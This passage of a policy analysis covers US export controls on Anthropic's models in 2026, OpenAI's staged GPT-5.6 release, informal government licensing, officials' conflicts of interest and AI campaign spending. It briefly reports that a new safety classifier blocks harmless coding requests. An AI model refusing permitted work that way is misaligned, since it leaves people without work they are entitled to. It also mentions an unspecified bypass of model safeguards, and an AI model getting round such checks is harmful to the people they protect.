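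Officials also gave reasons that had little to do with the bypass. One said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks (Axios, *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos.

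Each reason called for a different remedy. Anthropic could repair a weak safeguard and vet its customers more carefully, but it could do little about the state of the government's networks except wait. The letter gave no details of the security concern, so the company didn't know at first what it would have to do to get the controls lifted. On 18 June, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Commerce, among other things, what the criteria and timeline were for restoring access and who would decide.

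### Where the 18 days went

Anthropic has not published the date on which it finished repairing the safeguard, so any division of the 18 days is approximate.

Negotiation took up most of the first four days. Senior technical staff from Anthropic had reached Washington by Sunday 14 June. By Tuesday the talks had ended in an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan.

Over the next ten days, Anthropic negotiated with the government while it trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model and blocks dangerous ones. Politico reported that by 18 June the two sides were working on a deal. They talked every day, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, and the talks led to the partial return of Mythos on 26 June.

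The last four days seem to have been spent mostly waiting for a decision. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* reported on 27 June that other agencies had concluded Fable could safely return, but that the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet agreed. Talks were due to continue over the weekend, so some of this time still went to negotiation. Anthropic restored Fable the day after Commerce lifted the controls.

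The repair therefore probably took no more than 15 days, and may have taken far fewer. The repair doesn't explain the two weeks without Mythos, because the new classifier was for Fable. Commerce let Mythos return once there was a list of approved organisations, which suggests that the sides spent at least part of those two weeks settling who could use the model.

Restoring access also took more agreement than cutting it off. Commerce both imposed and withdrew the controls. It imposed them without a formal review by other departments, but restoring Fable had to wait for the Pentagon and the NSA. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said afterwards that the work had been meant to "ensure alignment across the U.S. Government", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The restriction took about a day to impose and 18 to remove, perhaps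 because an official who fears blame for a bad approval has good reason to want other agencies to agree first.

### The conditions of return

Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three commitments by Anthropic, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company must:

- look for security risks in its models and deal with them;
- work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases;
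- tell the government about malicious activity.

The second commitment matters most for the speed of later launches. Steptoe interprets it as a duty to coordinate those launches with the government, although the detailed terms are not public. In its announcement, Anthropic promised to give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards for those models. It also promised computing power for joint research and staff to work alongside government testers. The tests might add little delay if they can start while Anthropic is still finishing a model, but Anthropic set no time limit for them.

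CAISI tested the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. CAISI was no longer publishing its reviews, so the public learned of this verdict from Anthropic, the company it favoured. If Anthropic's account is correct, the government's own testers thought highly of the old safeguards, which the government had treated as an emergency.

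Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter contains no criteria for doing so and no right to a hearing or an appeal. On 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos to more Glasswing partners in America and abroad, although it no longer needed a licence for any of them.

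### Emergency, misunderstanding or hostility

Officials say they intervened because they faced an emergency and Anthropic would not act. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks said that the government had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of "begging", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything and said that the first call contained no details, only a demand to take Fable down.

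The case for caution was reasonable. Anthropic itself had described Mythos as too dangerous for general release. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if users could easily bypass Fable's safeguards, the risks could be large enough to justify intervention in any other technology. Officials had only hours to judge a report that several companies seemed to take seriously, and a short pause while the NSA and CAISI examined it would have been easy to defend. Keeping Fable offline for 18 days is harder to defend if much weaker models, which stayed on sale, could do the same things. Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", but Commerce has not published that evaluation.

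Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding, and some evidence suggests that parts of the government were acting in conflict with each other. The company says the US government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic also says it received explicit approval to release the model. Three days after the launch, officials were calling the release a national security threat. The testers' conclusions may not have reached or persuaded the people who made the decision.

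But the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. That looks more like a disagreement between agencies than a misunderstanding. Three calls with Amodei and several days of meetings with Anthropic's engineers would have cleared up a simple misunderstanding.

The evidence for hostility comes largely from officials. "They screwed us," one told Axios, which attributed the shutdown partly to personality clashes. Officials also resented Anthropic's choice of an outside expert whom they regarded as a "radical Democrat". The company was already fighting the Pentagon over the military use of its models. Lutnick addressed the letters restoring access to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, rather than to Amodei, which Spencer Fane takes as a sign that the two sides were negotiating around a personal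 quarrel. Steptoe reports that Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the government was targeting Anthropic or taking national security to an extreme.

Sacks and a White House official denied any link to the Pentagon dispute. Their denials prove little, but other facts also make a plan to damage Anthropic less likely. Lutnick and Bessent helped settle the dispute. OpenAI had much better relations with the White House, yet on the day Mythos partly returned, it released its own new model only to a small group of partners at the government's request. An administration that only wanted to punish Anthropic would have had no reason to make that request.

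Distrust explains more of what happened than personal hostility does. Officials approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would receive Mythos. Anthropic later told them about roughly 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The administration then threatened export controls, about two weeks before it imposed them. A source close to Anthropic says Anthropic cut off the firm's access when asked, without needing the threat. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* notes that much of this account comes from anonymous sources in the Washington Post, whose owner, Jeff Bezos, is Amazon's executive chairman.

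Officials who already thought the company careless about access were unlikely to accept its assurance that the bypass was minor. Uren thinks Anthropic should have agreed to reassess its safeguards, and a source familiar with the government's thinking said a pause would have prevented the directive. This is plausible, but a pause would also have meant taking a model off the market because officials asked, with no published test for when it could return.

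Amazon's warning therefore seems to have triggered a measure that some officials already wanted. They probably believed the danger was real. The public evidence about the bypass itself doesn't justify the length of the shutdown, and a formal process could have established that within days by running Amazon's test on other models.

### What the shutdown cost

Neither Anthropic nor the government has published an estimate of the total cost. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, but not how many were using it when it went offline. Axios reported that developers' automated work froze partway through and that companies hurried to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. It gave no figures for how many switched or came back.

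Subscribers' loss is partly measurable. Anthropic had included Fable in several paid plans at no extra charge for 14 days, until 22 June, but customers got less than four of them. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) describes this as the government shortening the promotion for Anthropic's most expensive model. After Fable returned, Anthropic included it in plans again and eventually extended the offer to 12 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Subscribers therefore recovered most of the lost days, at Anthropic's expense.

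Business customers had less protection. Spencer Fane observes that many contracts give credits for short outages and may let a customer leave after a very long one, but do not cover an outage of 18 days.

The controls hurt some of the defenders they were supposed to help. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban covered cyber defenders in allied countries, and that the partial return of 26 June included only American organisations. Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos, according to a Nextgov report that GovConWire cites. No source gives the number of flaws that went unrepaired as a result.

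The new classifier has a drawback that outlasted the shutdown. It blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and passes them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic promised to reduce these errors but did not publish their rate.

For Anthropic, the largest risk was to its plans to sell shares to the public. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May. Bove (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government's ability to turn off the company's models at will could hinder an offering.

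Other developers had to account for the same risk. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order's voluntary procedure. A developer comparing a 30-day review with the chance of a shutdown might choose the review even if it thought the model was safe. Suppose a shutdown would last 18 days and cost five times as much per day as a delay before launch, because customers already depend on the model. The shutdown would then cost as much as a 90-day delay, so a review that delayed launch by the full 30 days would be worth accepting if it removed a shutdown risk of more than one in three. If the review delayed launch by only five days, it would be worth accepting to remove a risk above about 6%.

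## The staged release of GPT-5.6 and the releases that followed

On 26 June 2026, the day some American organisations got Claude Mythos 5 back, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models to about 20 customers instead of the public. Officials had asked for this and OpenAI agreed, though no export control or other order required it.

### Thirteen days from preview to public launch

OpenAI began working with the administration on the release before 12 June, when the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's models, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. On 24 June, Sam Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. By the next day, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House Office of Science and Technology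 Policy had asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

The source said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) partly supports that comparison. On one test of exploiting software flaws, Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview while generating about a third as much text. But in OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not complete an attack on its own. OpenAI therefore rated it below "Critical", the level of hacking ability that calls for its strictest safeguards.

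The preview also delayed two weaker models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI said that Terra performed about as well as the existing GPT-5.5 at half the price, so for many of its customers the delay mainly meant a longer wait for a lower price. Officials may still have had reason to include these two, since all three models improved at hacking when they had more time to reason.

CAISI tested the models during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On the night of 7 to 8 July, Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". OpenAI announced that all three models would launch publicly on 9 July.

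On 26 June, Altman wrote that the company was launching a preview "instead of the open access launch we were planning on", according to the Center for American Progress. Compared with that plan, the public waited 13 days longer, including two days after the green light, while the preview customers had no added delay. Altman had told staff that he hoped for a wide release a "couple of weeks" after the preview, so the length of the delay was no surprise.

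The review lasted longer than the delay. If the early talks count as part of it, the review took at least 25 days, from 12 June or earlier until 7 July. Because it started early, at least 14 of those days overlapped with OpenAI's launch preparations, so the review added 11 days. The public launch followed two days later, for a total delay of 13 days.

The government may also have added fewer than thirteen days. OpenAI's announcement attributes the phased release partly to the company's uncertainty about how people might use the model or combine it with other tools. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that human testers were to spend two more weeks attacking the safeguards before the wider launch. If OpenAI would have held a one-week preview anyway, the government added only six days.

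### Why a request can work like a licence

A White House official denied that the government had approved the release, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted." The official cited the June executive order's clause against mandatory licensing and described all tests and meetings as voluntary. OpenAI also described its cooperation as voluntary, but said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks.

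In both accounts, officials made a request, tested the models and issued no order. The accounts differ on whether OpenAI needed the government's agreement to launch. The law did not require it, but Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to approve the model, which is hard to reconcile in practice with the statement that nobody's permission was necessary.

OpenAI also had the example of Anthropic, whose Fable was still offline on 26 June. Without published criteria, OpenAI couldn't know whether refusing the request would bring a letter like the one Anthropic had received. If a shutdown would be as harmful to a developer as a 90-day delay, as in the earlier example, a 13-day wait is worth accepting when refusal would raise the risk of a shutdown by more than about 14 percentage points. A developer may accept the wait even if officials make no threat and don't intend to punish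 a refusal, because it acts on its own estimate of the risk.

Fear of a shutdown probably wasn't OpenAI's only motive. It had started cooperating before Commerce acted against Anthropic, and it wanted a say in the framework officials were still writing. It was also exploring a public share offering, which a dispute with the government could have complicated. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered. The nearest thing to a refusal came on 12 June, when Dario Amodei argued against withdrawing Fable. Commerce imposed its controls that same day.

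An informal licence can be quicker than a statutory one because officials skip the paperwork. But an applicant under a licensing law can usually read the criteria, expect a written answer and appeal against a refusal. OpenAI could do none of these things, and if the preview had lasted 60 days, it could not have cited a rule against the delay.

### The dispute over "de facto licensing"

*The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) appeared three days after the preview began. Lee had wondered since Anthropic's shutdown whether the government was singling out one company, and took the request to OpenAI as a sign that it was not. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, also sees an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was turning existing legal powers into a "backdoor licensing regime".

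The Center for American Progress argues that no single step created a licensing system but that together the steps amount to one. It also says the reported green light formalised government approval. That goes too far, because an anonymous source's description of a decision doesn't make the approval formal.

The label is open to reasonable objections. The executive order rules out mandatory licensing under its procedure, and both OpenAI and the officials treated the preview as a temporary measure until the framework was ready. The request concerned a few very capable models, whereas a licensing law normally keeps every product of a certain kind off the market until an official approves it. Two companies' experience in one month could also reflect an improvised reaction to a new danger more than a lasting system.

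The release of GPT-5.6 fits the definition of de facto licensing well, because OpenAI had a launch date, gave it up at officials' request, and launched after they were satisfied. It is less clear whether later releases fit. Large developers now routinely give the government models to test, but they can do that without waiting for a verdict. Calling this de facto licensing would require evidence that they hold finished models back until officials answer.

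Some people might accept the label and still think a delay of a week or two is worthwhile. A dangerous model could help criminals break into hospitals or banks, and a short preview gives selected defenders time to fix their software first. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription company Every, called government involvement "actually super important", provided it balanced safety with broad access.

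But 13 days is a substantial part of a frontier model's commercial life. OpenAI launched the more capable GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 69 days after its planned date for GPT-5.6, so the delay took up about 19% of that period. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, argued that developers' constant competition to overtake one another had helped drive AI's rapid progress. David Sacks, who has AI investments, warned that restricting access to the best American models would undercut Trump's strategy for winning the AI race.

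The benefit is also uncertain. Axios cites two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. If those evaluations are right, keeping Sol from the public for two weeks would have done little to keep such abilities from attackers. Axios also did not report that CAISI's tests found any faults.

The "small price" argument is strongest when the developer knows when the wait will end. Mark Pincus, the founder of the games company Zynga and an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but found it "hard to build when there's a moving target". A wait that might last two weeks or two months is harder for a developer to plan around than 13 days it knows about in advance.

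### Choosing customers as well as dates

It is unclear how much control officials had over the preview list. In its announcement, OpenAI says only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. The company told Roytburg and Nolan that it sent names and the government gave feedback, and that the list would grow the following week. The Next Web (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the government approved access customer by customer. OpenAI had not named any of the roughly 20 approved customers when O'Brien (2026) covered the launch in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, so outsiders couldn't check who had benefited.

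A government that chooses which customers get a model first can distort competition between them in a way that delaying the model for everyone doesn't. If two companies sell security testing and the government postpones a model for both by 13 days, neither gains on the other. If it lets only one of them into a 13-day preview, that company can offer its clients a better service while its rival waits. If the same company were favoured with every model and a new one came out every 69 days, it would have the better tool about 19% of the time.

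Officials have legitimate reasons to look at the names. They may know that a customer has ties to a hostile government, or that a utility urgently needs to repair its systems. But an official who must clear a list quickly will probably prefer organisations the government already knows, which favours large American companies over start-ups and foreign firms. That preference also rewards companies that can afford to lobby. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, objected to "appointees in Washington deciding who's in and who's out".

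Developers play favourites too, and may prefer big customers or their own investors. But a business turned away by Anthropic can try OpenAI or Google. If one government office approves every developer's list, a business it rejects must wait for the public launch.

This is why CNBC's report on Gold Eagle, the approval programme mentioned earlier, mattered. It appeared on 17 July, eight days after the date set for GPT-5.6's public launch. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) cites it as evidence that the administration was already dictating access. Quartz (2026) instead describes the administration as "moving to take control", which put the future of Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar Daybreak programme in doubt. Both articles rely on CNBC's anonymous sources, so they count as one piece of evidence. The White House again called participation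 voluntary.

If CNBC was right, officials kept a say over which customers could use the model after they had stopped holding back its release. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, had already described a "quiet relocation" of decisions about access out of open politics. Later evidence is mixed. According to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026), only selected American organisations could use Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited organisations to apply for Mythos through the company's own verification programmes. Anthropic evidently still handles applications, but officials could be approving the results.

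### Releases after the August framework

The framework that officials completed in August was supposed to replace this kind of improvisation. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it provides for a 30-day review by various officials rather than a single office. During the review, the models must stay in high-security environments, with restricted employee access and detailed logs of who uses them. These precautions reduce the risk of theft but could take time to set up.

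The table lists the main American launches since then, up to 5 December.

| Launch in 2026 | Models | What is known about US government testing | Known postponement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Nothing specific | None |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI submitted it before release | OpenAI delayed it to add safeguards |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Officials wanted American agencies to test them before Britain did | None |
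| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon, for selected partners | Google gave the government early access | Google missed its own June target for a major model |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon | Nothing specific | None |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Nothing specific | None |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Nothing specific | None, though OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |

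Neither the government nor the developers appear to have published how long any of these reviews took, or when they began and ended. There is no public evidence that a review postponed any of these launches.

GPT-6 Astra should have been a demanding test of the framework, because OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the Critical level for hacking. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Fortune (2026) that the company had done its "standard testing process" with the government, but declined to explain what that was. OpenAI had already slowed the release to add safety tests, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The government could have finished its review during that pause and added no delay.

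Google also had its own reasons to wait. Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, reports that the company's chief executive had promised a major model for June, and that Google at first gave Argon only to cybersecurity partners while it took part in the voluntary government process. Koray Kavukçuoğlu, Google's chief AI architect, said releasing such abilities safely "requires a phased approach", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. It is unclear when Google released Argon more widely, although it published Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, on 13 October. The next Gemini 4 model, Carbon, followed two weeks later, according to Deutscher (2026), *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades*.

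Officials probably tested Anthropic's autumn models as well, because the company had promised them early access when it got Fable back. A developer can disclose the scale of a test without revealing its contents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, for example, reports that Trajectory Labs, a private testing company, spent about 74 hours attacking the model's safeguards and sent more than 6,500 requests. Similar figures for a government review would let outsiders judge whether officials spent most of their 30 days testing or waiting.

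The public's wait after a model's first release seems to have become shorter since GPT-5.6, when it was 13 days. When GPT-6 Astra went to selected organisations on 3 September, OpenAI promised it to paying customers "in the coming days". On 17 November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached paying subscribers and outside developers on the same day, as Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. Anthropic also made Fable 5.2 available to all users at launch.

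This doesn't establish that reviews are getting faster. Officials may now receive models earlier, or may need less time for an upgrade of a model they have already tested. Developers may also be building a 30-day review into their schedules, which would hide the delay from outsiders. Measuring the delay would require three dates for each model: when the government received it, when officials answered, and when the developer would otherwise have launched it. The third date is public for GPT-5.6 only because Altman announced that OpenAI had missed it.

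## Officials with interests in the companies they oversee

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public once officials were satisfied with it, but nobody had published their criteria. Officials with such discretion can help or hurt a company without outsiders noticing, so it matters what they and their agencies stand to gain. In 2025 and 2026, a White House adviser kept hundreds of technology investments, the Pentagon bought AI from developers whose models it also helps to review, and AI companies and their executives put tens of millions of dollars into election campaigns.

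Proving that an interest changed a decision requires evidence that the official would have decided differently without that interest. The available evidence usually shows only who spoke to whom and when.

### The investments David Sacks kept

David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026, co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures. He joined the government on condition that he could keep working at Craft, according to The New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025). He could do both jobs because he was a special government employee, a status for temporary experts that limits service to 130 days.

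A criminal statute normally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. The White House gave Sacks two waivers, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI, on the grounds that his remaining investments were "not so substantial" as to influence his work. According to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, the White House acknowledged that he would be able to affect the value of his own cryptocurrency investments.

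Sacks and Craft sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency holdings, of which at least $85 million was his own (Weiss, 2025, *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*). He also gave up stakes in Amazon, Meta and xAI, which all have a direct interest in frontier models. The Times found that he still held 708 technology investments, directly or through Craft, including at least 449 in companies with ties to AI.

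The White House said Sacks had sold or begun to sell over 99% of the holdings that might raise a conflict. Both figures could be right, because they depend on what counts as an AI company. The waiver listed only 11 of the 449 as AI interests and the rest as software or hardware makers, although 41 of the companies have "AI" in their names. Sacks's public filings don't give the value of his remaining stakes or the dates of his sales, so outsiders can't work out whether he gained or lost by serving.

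Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) reports that the Office of Government Ethics approved Sacks's waivers. It also reports that he said on his podcast that he had lost money and had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of promising investments. His lawyers argued that Congress created his status to bring private-sector experts into government, according to TheWrap's *David Sacks Calls NYT Conflict-of-Interest ‘Hit Piece’ a ‘Willful Misunderstanding’*. Kathleen Clark, an expert on government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked a rigorous, objective analysis. The ethics office's approval is also less reassuring than usual because Trump had fired its director a month before the first waiver, according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*.

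### Which way those investments push

Craft's investments include Replit, an AI coding start-up, and Anduril, a defence contractor, according to Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). Start-ups that build products on other companies' models usually do better when the best models are released early to everyone than when a few large partners get them first. Sacks's remaining investments therefore give him a reason to favour fast, broad releases.

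His public positions are consistent with this. When he left his post, he became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, whose members include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, according to Mitchell's *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (2026). Moriarty's *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026) reports that in June he warned that America could lose a six-to-nine-month lead over China through overregulation. In September he suggested that fears of AI were becoming "a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He did praise the June executive order after Trump signed it, and NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) reports that he stressed that it forbids licensing.

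The cancelled signing in May, which followed Sacks's phone call to Trump, is the decision he most likely changed. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, also says the cancellation was reportedly linked to his concerns. The evidence that he had influence is fairly good, even if Musk and Zuckerberg made similar calls. There is no comparable evidence that his investments were the reason. Sacks has long opposed AI regulation and could have made the same call without owning any shares. Conflict-of-interest rules have to apply before anyone has proved a bad motive, because motives are hard to prove in cases like this one.

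Sacks also has ties to Innovation Council Action, a campaign group that wants less regulation of AI. Two of its three directors are senior executives at Craft, according to a company filing described in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* (Hashim, 2026). Craft replied that it is not a donor to the group or involved with it, and that employees may serve on boards in a personal capacity. The group promised to spend $100 million on the 2026 midterm elections, but Hashim found no sign of the money, so the group has probably had little effect so far.

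### The Pentagon as customer and reviewer

The Pentagon has a conflict of interest even if none of its officials own shares in AI companies, because it buys models and also helps decide, through the NSA, which models need review. In June 2026, three days after Trump signed the order on reviews, the administration told national security agencies to adopt AI faster, in a memorandum described by EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

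Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on a court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on the 26th.

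The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The argument was therefore mostly about whether the company or the government should have the final say over how the military uses a model.

Hegseth then announced on social media that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, and Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, as Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) recounts. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic.

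On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "supply chain risk", a label for products that could endanger government systems. Three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave most of the reasons in a memorandum. He cited the refusal, Anthropic's ability to change the model, and an episode in which one of its executives questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. He wrote that this made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding.

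### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Supply chain security law of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| First ruling in 2026 | 26 March: blocks the designation for the time being | 8 April: declines to pause it |
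| Main ruling in 2026 | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Next step | The government was expected to appeal | On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the Pentagon had punished a critic. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which did not fit a genuine fear of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that Michael later confirmed Anthropic was still a designated risk, which he could do because of the second designation.

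The majority in Washington read the 2018 law broadly. The judges held that shaping Claude's behavior, as Anthropic does each time it trains a new version, could count as manipulating the product even if the company meant well. They also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was about deception and sabotage, and warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

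Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

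Both cases concern what the Pentagon buys rather than releases. But a department fighting a developer in court has a reason to delay when that developer needs its approval. It could also offer quick approval in return for better contract terms. Suppliers who accept the Pentagon's terms would then have shorter waits than those who don't.

The return of Fable 5 fits this pattern only loosely. On 3 June, Hegseth refused to reconsider the designation, nine days before the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's models. Late that month, the Pentagon and the NSA were the last to agree that Fable could come back. But Commerce, not the Pentagon, had imposed the controls, and parts of the NSA had themselves lost access to Mythos. The Pentagon clearly had an interest in the outcome, but the evidence that it prolonged the shutdown is circumstantial.

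OpenAI's experience shows that a better relationship with the government doesn't guarantee a quick launch. Officials held back the public release of GPT-5.6 about four months after OpenAI signed its contract. This is not so surprising, because a government customer can use the model without a public release.

### What a head start is worth to a security agency

The NSA also has a reason unrelated to contracts for wanting models early. When a model finds an unknown flaw in widely used software, an intelligence agency can tell the software's maker or keep the flaw secret and use it to spy. The secret is less useful once outside partners have the same model, because they can also find the flaw and repair it.

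Suppose an agency finds one useful flaw a day, and partners repair all of them as soon as they get the model. In a 10-day head start, the agency would find 10 flaws and could use each for about 5 days on average, or 50 flaw-days. In a 30-day head start, it would find 30 flaws and could use each for about 15 days, or 450 flaw-days. Tripling the head start would make it nine times as valuable, but only about three and a half times as valuable if every repair took another 60 days.

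An agency with this interest would want to use all 30 days the executive order allows and to keep the list of partners short. Other officials want the opposite, because American hospitals and banks run the same software and need the repairs.

The public evidence is about defence. One official wanted Fable kept offline until the government had strengthened its own systems, and others wanted American systems secured before British testers got new models. These statements show that officials value a head start, but not that anyone delayed a release to keep a flaw usable. Any records of such a delay would almost certainly be secret.

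### Campaign money

The largest AI campaign group is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but not give to candidates). It supports rapid AI development and light regulation. It and its affiliates had raised $50.8 million by the end of 2025, including $12.5 million each from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna also gave. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave another $12.5 million in February 2026, and the network has since reported raising $80.8 million and spending $37.6 million, according to Citation Needed, a site that tracks federal filings.

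Anthropic has funded the opposing side, announcing a $20 million gift in February 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit that opposes federal efforts to block state AI laws without adequate federal safeguards (WYSU, 2026). The super PACs tied to that nonprofit have spent $24.7 million, according to Citation Needed. Both networks include nonprofits that don't have to name their donors, so the filings understate the amount of money involved and don't identify all of its sources.

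When an article reposted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office was published, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries. Public First Action's candidates had all won except Alex Bores in New York, whom Leading the Future opposed. These records are weak evidence of the power of money, because campaign groups like to back probable winners. Bores's defeat may have mattered more than all the victories if it made other legislators nervous about regulating AI.

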